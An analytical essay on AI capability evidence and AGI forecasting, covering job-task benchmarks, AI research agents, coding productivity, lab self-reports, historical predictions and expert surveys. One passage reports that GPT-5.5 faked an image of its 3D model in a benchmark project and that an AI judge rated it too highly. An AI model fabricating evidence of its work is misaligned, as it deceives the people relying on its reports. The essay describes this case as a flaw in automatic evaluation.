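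Gradual improvement can produce a jump as abrupt as the one from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2, because a client needs the whole project to be good. Suppose a project has ten parts that all have to be right. A system that gets each part right 84% of the time completes 17% of such projects, and one that gets each right 92% of the time completes 43%. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found mostly gradual and widespread improvement in AI systems' work on text-based job tasks, based on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers.

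The results are harder to connect to time horizons, because AI systems do no worse on the index's projects that take people longer. They fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finish some long ones in minutes. METR (2026) acknowledges that time horizons differ greatly between kinds of work and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. A forecaster therefore can't convert a software time horizon into the share of remote work that AI can do.

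The index also shows how an automatic test can overlook a missing ability. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its scores for older systems matched those of human reviewers. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, while human reviewers gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model. To notice this, a judge would have to open the model in the right program, and AI systems, including both the judge and the systems it was scoring, are still bad at operating such programs.

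Even a perfect score would leave much of a job untested, because the index excludes projects that involve talking to clients or can only be judged over a long period. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on such tests to rise with practical usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI systems could take over whole professions.

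### Two rejected papers

Researchers must make judgements that, in work for a client, the client's instructions usually settle in advance. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when changes in tabular data make an AI system's predictions unreliable. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to pay for the AI system, and more money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference.

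The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although the researchers had to patch one fault in the software that ran the agents. Eleven collaborators had answered a question about this beforehand, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, after small experiments. It then spent most of its remaining time arguing that no such approach could work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". An AI reviewer the agents consulted never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made. The agents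 mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

A lack of judgement explains this better than a weak test or a slow organisation. The reviewers had worked on the same questions for months, and the agents were free to act on their own decisions. Still, the study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not simply report that they had found no answer. The study had no comparison with human researchers who were new to the questions and had six days to answer them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team were already known for doubting that an intelligence explosion is imminent.

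To check whether the software around Opus 4.8 had caused its mistakes, the researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own programming software. Sol made many of the same mistakes. It ran out of money after about two days, having spent most of it trying out ideas before testing any on a larger scale. But it found and used a kind of real data that Opus 4.8 had mostly replaced with artificial examples.

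These experiments don't show whether the gap is closing. Pilot runs of Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning produced worse papers, so the systems' research improves with more reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest system because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. They also accept that AI research might speed up greatly without agents that can answer open-ended questions, since much of the work may consist of improving a known score.

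### From writing code to releasing software

At software companies, people decide what to do with the code that AI systems write. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar programmers who had not. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved changes to the code, by 40%. Interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. MIT Sloan reports that this increase led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

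(Accounts of the research differ. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) gives 741% more code and 20% more releases. The first figure may measure something other than commits, but the second conflicts with MIT Sloan's.)

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If A is AI effort, H is human effort and both matter equally, output is

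Y = ((A⁻³ + H⁻³)/2)^(−1/3)

This average is stricter than the harmonic mean but less strict than the minimum. If H stays at 1, raising A by 40%, 140% and 180% raises output by 14%, 23% and 24%, respectively. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the result is close to the 30% increase in releases. The calculation also shows that the gap between coding and releases can widen with each generation of tools even as the AI systems improve.

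The organisation may be slow because the AI systems lack something. People review code and decide what to release partly because they don't trust AI systems to do it, and METR's merge study gives them some reason not to. If better systems could take over these steps, human effort would no longer limit the result. In early 2025, when the best systems could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves, METR also found that AI slowed open-source programmers down.

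More capable systems would still face some limits. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four large marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. People may have had no more time for apps, or the new ones may not have been worth using, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

### Bun and the Erdős problems

AI systems have done much better on some real work. AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in 11 days. The job involved 535,496 lines of code. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had succeeded on open Erdős problems, mathematical questions that Paul Erdős posed and nobody had answered.

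The software port and the mathematical proof show that AI systems can succeed outside artificial tests. But both kinds of work are unusually easy to check. A ported program should do what the original did, and mathematicians can check a proof step by step. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had no comparable way to tell whether their research was any good.

The solutions to Erdős problems are evidence against the claim that AI systems can only repeat what they have read, because solving an open problem requires at least a new combination of ideas. They are weaker evidence of the judgement needed to choose a research problem, since Erdős had already chosen these. The successes also don't show how many attempts failed, which matters to anyone paying for the attempts. The speed of the Bun port is impressive, but it doesn't show how easily people can maintain the resulting code.

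Ease of checking plausibly explains which tasks AI systems do well, but the evidence is incomplete. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* reports a test of this explanation on METR's tasks. GPT-5.4 rated each task on about 25 properties, such as whether an AI system could easily check its own score and whether known methods were enough. The author then looked for properties that made four AI systems do better or worse than the length of the task would predict, and found almost none. Tasks that needed only known methods stood out slightly, and on only one of the measures. The author still believes in the pattern and suspects that METR's tasks are too similar to reveal it, which is reasonable because they are all software tasks that a program can score.

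### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies can observe research that outsiders never see. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI system Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But the figure is self-reported and relies on ratings by Anthropic's own AI systems. Such ratings can exaggerate progress as well as ability. The Remote Labor Index's AI judge was accurate for older systems but overrated newer ones by a factor of two or three. There is no evidence that Anthropic's ratings have the same fault, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

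The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure the speed of research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The share can rise because employees have become more willing to delegate, even if the AI has not improved.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. In July, OpenAI had advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers weeks when training a smaller system. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page document about Sol does not mention this.

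According to Naam, OpenAI's results on real research tasks changed little during 2026. In the same year, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% even in the stricter conditions. If Naam is right, the gap between test scores and research performance widened at OpenAI. AI systems may lack something the research tasks require, but the tasks might also be too few or too hard to show a modest improvement. The lack of change on one company's tasks is consistent with either explanation.

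Kirgis and colleagues' finding is compatible with METR's estimate in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, because the two concern different companies and measure different things. AI systems can speed up a company by writing code and running experiments for its researchers, even if they rarely complete a research project by themselves. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer systems and more papers, which would show more directly whether AI systems are acquiring the judgement they lacked.

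## Past predictions and present expert opinion

Optimists and sceptics about AGI both cite the other side's past mistakes. Sceptics point to forecasters who ignored aspects of intelligence that machines lacked and predicted AGI by a date that has since passed. Among the mistakes optimists cite are claims that no machine could do a certain task without some human quality, made before a machine did that task.

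### Dates that passed

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, predicted that ten people would make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language and abstraction. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said it had misquoted him.

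It is hard to say which omission made these forecasts fail, because the hardware was also inadequate. The fastest computer of 1965 did about three million operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec later estimated that matching a human brain takes about ten trillion. If he was right, the computers of 1965 were too slow by a factor of about three million, and Simon's forecast would probably have failed even if nothing else had been missing.

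Moravec's own forecast is a cleaner case. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he extended the trend in computing power and concluded that a supercomputer would match the brain by about 2010. He was right about the hardware, since supercomputers passed ten trillion operations a second before then. But people also remember 2010 as his date for human-level AI, which did not appear. A mistake about the brain's computing power would not easily explain this. If computing power doubles every year, even a hundredfold underestimate moves the date by less than seven years (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6). The forecast left out how to build a mind once the hardware existed, and in 2010 nobody knew. (Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report of 2020 also started from the brain and now looks too late, so comparisons of this kind can err in either direction.)

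### Barriers that fell

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that brains work by applying rules to symbols, reported in 1965 that chess programs could not yet beat even amateurs. Two years later a program from MIT beat him. He maintained that he had described only the programs of the time and had made no claim about the limits of later ones.

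In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue won a single game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter conceded that chess did not require thought, as he had once believed it did. Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov in 1997, nearly thirty years later than Simon and Newell had predicted. It examined about 200 million positions a second and had no general intelligence.

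Similar claims about language models have proved wrong. In a January 2022 interview, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a vastly more powerful successor to GPT-3 would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought that everybody knows this but no text explains it. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about such situations.

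In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen illustrated how brittle AI was by pointing out that it could not infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* agreed that AI was brittle, but suspected that by the time a machine could make this inference, human-level AI would not be far off. Language models have made such inferences for several years, so whether the commenter was right depends on how long "not far off" is.

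Kurzweil has used computers' past progress as a general argument. According to The New Atlantis (2009), he answered critics at a conference that year by listing things that people had said computers could not do but that computers now could. The reporter added that there were presumably many more things that computers could not yet do but eventually would.

### Why both lists contain only failures

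Until AGI arrives, the only errors anyone can observe in forecasts of its arrival are dates that were too early. A sceptic's list of failed forecasts would therefore contain nothing else, even if most forecasters had been too cautious. Claims that machines will never do something can be refuted but never confirmed, so an optimist's list of settled cases will contain only refuted claims, however good the critics' judgement was.

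People also remember bold mistakes better than sensible predictions. In December 2022 Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up and would not be AGI. He was right on both counts, but his prediction is retold much less often than Hofstadter's prediction of a chess program that would rather talk about poetry. Researchers also tend to study famous predictions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analysed five cases, including the Dartmouth proposal, Dreyfus's criticism and a set of Kurzweil's predictions. Five famous cases can show how predictions go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

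The effect of selection can be large. Suppose critics who say that a task requires a certain quality initially seem equally likely to be good judges, who are right 80% of the time, or poor ones, who are right 30% of the time. If two claims picked at random both turn out false, the probability that the critics are good judges falls from 50% to about 8% (0.04/0.53). But if an optimist searched fifty claims to find two false ones, they are almost no evidence of poor judgment, because even good judges would have made about ten mistakes.

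Another weakness of the optimist's list is that it doesn't show what AGI can do without. Hofstadter thought that champion chess required general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that it doesn't, but AGI may still require whatever he had in mind. A machine may be able to replace human insight with rapid search in a game with fixed rules, but have no such substitute when it has to manage a company.

IBM's Watson system apparently lacked something that it needed for medicine but not for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which it won in 2011. The Scientist's *Speaking of Science* quotes the law professor Stanley Fish, who called the victory "a wholly formal achievement that involves no knowledge". IBM then tried to turn Watson into a medical adviser, with disappointing results, and in 2022 it agreed to sell much of its Watson health business.

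### Ninety-five predictions

A systematic collection of predictions is better evidence than a list of anecdotes. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers had compiled by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Experts made 62 of the dated predictions, and journalists, writers and other non-experts made the other 33.

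Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year the predictor thought had a 50% chance, or the median answer in a survey. He had to use his judgement for phrases like "during this century". If somebody predicted only a system somewhat below or above human level, he used that date unadjusted.

The experts' predictions often differed by fifty years, and they were hard to distinguish from those of non-experts. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The pattern was much the same among the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had not detectably improved the accuracy of these dates, and that everyone should be much less certain about them.

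They also tested a popular joke that AI researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases. Only 12 of these predictions (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the joke seems unfair.

The study is good evidence that experts' dates deserve little confidence, but it doesn't show that the recent dates were wrong. A researcher who said "twenty years" in 1970 was wrong, but one who said it in 2008 was predicting 2028, which is close to some of today's most careful forecasts. A correct date wouldn't necessarily show skill, because someone who always says "twenty years" will eventually be right.

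Selection also affects the database. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a reanalysis, found that people who predict AI in public name earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. Six predictions made before 1980 were probably also systematically earlier than those made afterward. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed about ten times as many computer scientists, and most of them seem to have thought, correctly, that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Because Armstrong and Sotala took the median of each survey, Michie's survey counts as one prediction in their data. The reputation of early AI researchers for wild optimism therefore rests on a handful of people who chose to predict publicly.

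Armstrong and Sotala also explain why the experts might do badly. People become good at predictions when they make many similar ones and quickly learn which were right, as weather forecasters do. Nobody has received such feedback about the arrival of AGI. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which is steady work and spending, from "insight", which is a new idea. Managers can estimate how long grind will take, and even the predicted release dates of video games are seldom wildly wrong. Insight is harder to predict. Mathematicians rarely say when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that goal is more precisely defined than AGI. A forecaster who predicts the arrival of AGI from a trend in hardware is treating it as grind, and so has to argue that no further insight is necessary. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often left out this argument.

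### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves took up this point in an October 2011 essay in *MIT Technology Review*, "The Singularity Isn't Near". Kurzweil had predicted the singularity for 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that people could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these would happen by 2045.

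They based much of their case on what they called the complexity brake. The economist Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, quotes their claim that understanding the structure of the brain "is getting harder as we learn more". Evolution has shaped each brain circuit for its own purpose, so knowledge of one may reveal little about the next. Kling thought the same was true of cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that science sometimes gets simpler, as it did when Newton explained the motions of planets and falling objects with the same few laws.

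A small calculation shows how strong the brake would have to be. Suppose that scientists face 1,000 open questions about the brain and answer 100 a year, and that each answer raises r new questions on average. They then have to answer 1,000/(1 − r) questions in all:

| New questions per answer (r) | Questions to answer | Years at a steady pace | Years if the pace doubles every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
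| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 100 | 19 |
| 1 or more | no limit | never | never |

With r at 0.9, the brake makes the work take ten times as long at a steady pace, but only about three times as long if research accelerates as Kurzweil expected. If r stays at 1 or more, no acceleration helps. Allen and Greaves did not claim the brake was that strong. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that complexity will stop increasing one day because the brain is finite, but that the brake will govern progress "for the foreseeable future". They gave no estimate of anything like r, and AI Impacts makes a similar complaint. Knowing that progress is slow and much work remains isn't enough to determine whether people will reach the goal by a particular year.

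A week later, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was parodying. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Kurzweil gave a fuller answer in a later book, arguing that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, which he put at about 25 million bytes of information, and that much of the brain consists of similar pattern-recognising circuits repeated hundreds of millions of times. If so, the brain would be far simpler to describe than it looks.

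This is a good reply to the claim that every circuit needs its own explanation. But a short recipe can be very hard to find, and the genome works only inside a living cell that can already read it. The size of the recipe limits how much there is to discover, but it doesn't show how long that will take.

Cannon (2011) gave a different reply in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this argument and thought that even a good scan would be useless without knowledge of how the scanned parts behave.

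Fifteen years later, both sides seem to have been wrong about how AI would advance. Kurzweil expected scientists to have modelled and simulated every region of the brain by 2029, and to derive the methods for human-level AI from that work. They are nowhere near this. In 2024 researchers completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells, compared with roughly 86 billion in a person's. Progress in AI came instead from the third option, building from scratch, which Allen and Greaves had thought unlikely to move quickly. The engineers who trained large language models needed very little of the knowledge that the complexity brake was supposed to slow.

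Allen and Greaves could still be right that there will be no singularity by 2045. Kurzweil's dates look more plausible than they did in 2011, although his account of how AI would develop looks less plausible. A detailed understanding of the brain, the omitted aspect that Allen and Greaves named, has mattered much less than they expected, but some other omitted aspect may still matter a great deal.

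### What surveys of experts show

Only bold people make public predictions, but surveys also collect the views of others. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research and received 475 responses. Asked whether scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, 76% said that this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

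The question behind this figure covered all current approaches to AI, although sceptics often cite the result as a verdict on language models, and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents it that way. The question also did not specify a date, so someone who expects a new method in 2028 and AGI in 2030 could have answered "very unlikely". The 76% is a share of respondents, not a probability. If those respondents gave scaling a 20% chance of working and the others gave it 70%, the average would be 32%, which is too high to ignore.

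About 67% of respondents to the AAAI survey worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about 20% were students, and 53% were in North America. Academics may be more independent than employees of AI companies, but they see less of the companies' unreleased work. The project ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, before ARC-AGI-3 existed, when the best systems scored a few per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The answers are a good record of what researchers thought then, but the same people might answer differently now.

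The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, alongside members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave even odds that it will happen by 2050. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with even odds by 2047.

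The experts' median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. Their median probability that it will is 80%, so multiplying that by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 gives roughly a 40% chance overall, and the date by which AGI is as likely as not is later. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since a system could take over AI research years before it outperformed nearly every lawyer, teacher and accountant.

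The same survey asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. By Naam's account, Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours well before the end of the year, so all three medians were too low.

The experts' longer forecast looks even more cautious. Their median year for reaching 8 hours was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The median expert allowed about eight months to go from 1.5 hours to 3.4, but more than three years to go from 3.4 to 8, although each step takes about 1.2 doublings. Progress would have to slow down abruptly for both answers to be right. Some experts may have expected a bottleneck, but they may also just have felt that 8 hours was a long time.

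The institute has concluded from recent test results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is some evidence that the experts' predicted dates for AGI are too late, but it is weaker than it seems because the tests are only proxies. An expert can underestimate test scores and still be right that much of the work toward AGI will remain once systems score highly. Experts who expected AGI late because they thought scores would rise slowly should now expect it sooner, but those who think the tests omit something important have less reason to change their forecasts.

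Even careful surveys can word a question badly. According to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, the institute had to revise its first report after titotal and others pointed out such an error. The question had asked people to predict the panel's later judgement, but the report had treated their answers as probabilities of the outcome. Expecting 30% of the panel to choose a scenario is not the same as giving that scenario a 30% chance.

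Changes in a survey's median can also mislead, since the median may move only because different people took part. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) therefore follows individual forecasters with good records. During 2025 several of them moved their predicted dates for AGI later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. They were responding to the pace of visible progress, so their dates are better evidence about the recent past than about anything the tests leave out.

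### What five researchers say is missing

Surveys seldom reveal what the respondents think AI systems lack. Several prominent researchers have said so in interviews and essays.

LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to found his own company, thinks AI needs a world model, an internal representation of how the world works that lets a system predict the results of its actions and use those predictions to plan. He also wants systems to learn from video and other sensory data as well as text. In September 2026 he still denied that large language models are a viable path to human-level intelligence.

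Marcus agrees about world models but means something more explicit, such as a database of facts about objects and people that a program can inspect and update. He recommends combining neural networks with the rule-based symbolic methods that Dreyfus had attacked. He thinks language models alone will remain unreliable on problems that differ from their training data. In September 2026 he disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

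Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said the main deficiencies of AI agents included a lack of continual learning, which left them unable to remember what people told them, and poor use of computers, images and sound.

Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that AI systems generalise dramatically worse than people, who can learn to drive a car from a few hours of practice. He expected that within 5 to 20 years there would be a system that learns as well as a person, and thought that developing one would take research as well as scaling.

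Around the start of 2026, Hassabis said AI systems still lacked continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. He considered them inconsistent because systems that win medals in mathematics still make mistakes on easy problems. He thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs and put it 5 to 10 years away.

Karpathy, Sutskever and Hassabis made these remarks before GPT-6 Astra came out, and may have changed their minds about how much is missing or how long it will take.

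### Whether different diagnoses support one another

Sceptics disagree about what machines lack. The forum page *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, from the early 2010s, collects objections from well-known scientists and philosophers, including Lucas and Searle. Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot and then studied the brain, thought that intelligence depends on experience and training, which take time. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, doubted that machines would match people's ability to manipulate objects. Fisher and Severini call such sceptics an "eclectic group" with little in common besides their disbelief.

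At least two of these objections do not support a distant date for AGI. Searle's does not concern behaviour, and Moore's concerns physical work, which most definitions of AGI exclude.

Armstrong and Sotala argue that disagreement among experts gives reason to doubt all of them. If people with the same training and experience reach opposite conclusions, these can't be what led to those conclusions. The argument applies to the five researchers' theories about how to build AGI, since LeCun and Marcus can hardly both be right about what a world model should look like.

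The researchers' disagreements cast less doubt on their observations than on their explanations. Karpathy and Hassabis both say that AI systems don't keep learning, and Sutskever's complaint that they need too much practice is closely related. Anyone can check the basic observation, and Hendrycks and colleagues' score of zero for storing new memories reflects much the same thing. The experts do support one another here, though less than three independent witnesses would, because they work in the same small field and know each other's opinions.

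The probability that AGI requires at least one of the ingredients experts name depends considerably on how independent their judgments are. Suppose three experts each name a different ingredient, and each has a 30% chance of being right that AGI requires it. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one expert is right is about 66% (1 − 0.7³). If all three are reacting to the same few failures, so that they will be right or wrong together, the probability is 30%.

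Their interests may also have influenced them. LeCun's company works on world models, and Marcus has advocated hybrid systems for decades. This doesn't prove bias, since experts naturally work on what they think is most important. But it makes their views on which ingredient is missing weaker evidence than their agreement that something is missing, particularly when someone like Hassabis, whose company sells large language models, agrees.

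The predicted date of AGI depends most on whether the missing ingredients are alternatives or are all required. Suppose that each of three ingredients has an independent 25% chance of being discovered within three years. If any one of them would be enough for AGI, the chance of reaching it in that time is about 58% (1 − 0.75³). If AGI needs all three, the chance is under 2% (0.25³). A long list of missing ingredients can therefore describe either several routes to AGI or several obstacles on a single route. LeCun and Marcus mostly propose rival routes, whereas Hassabis's list reads more like a set of obstacles.

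Hassabis and Sutskever both believed that something important was missing, yet Hassabis expected AGI in 5 to 10 years, and Sutskever's shortest estimate was also 5 years. Even Sutskever's longest estimate, about 2045, is earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast of 2050.
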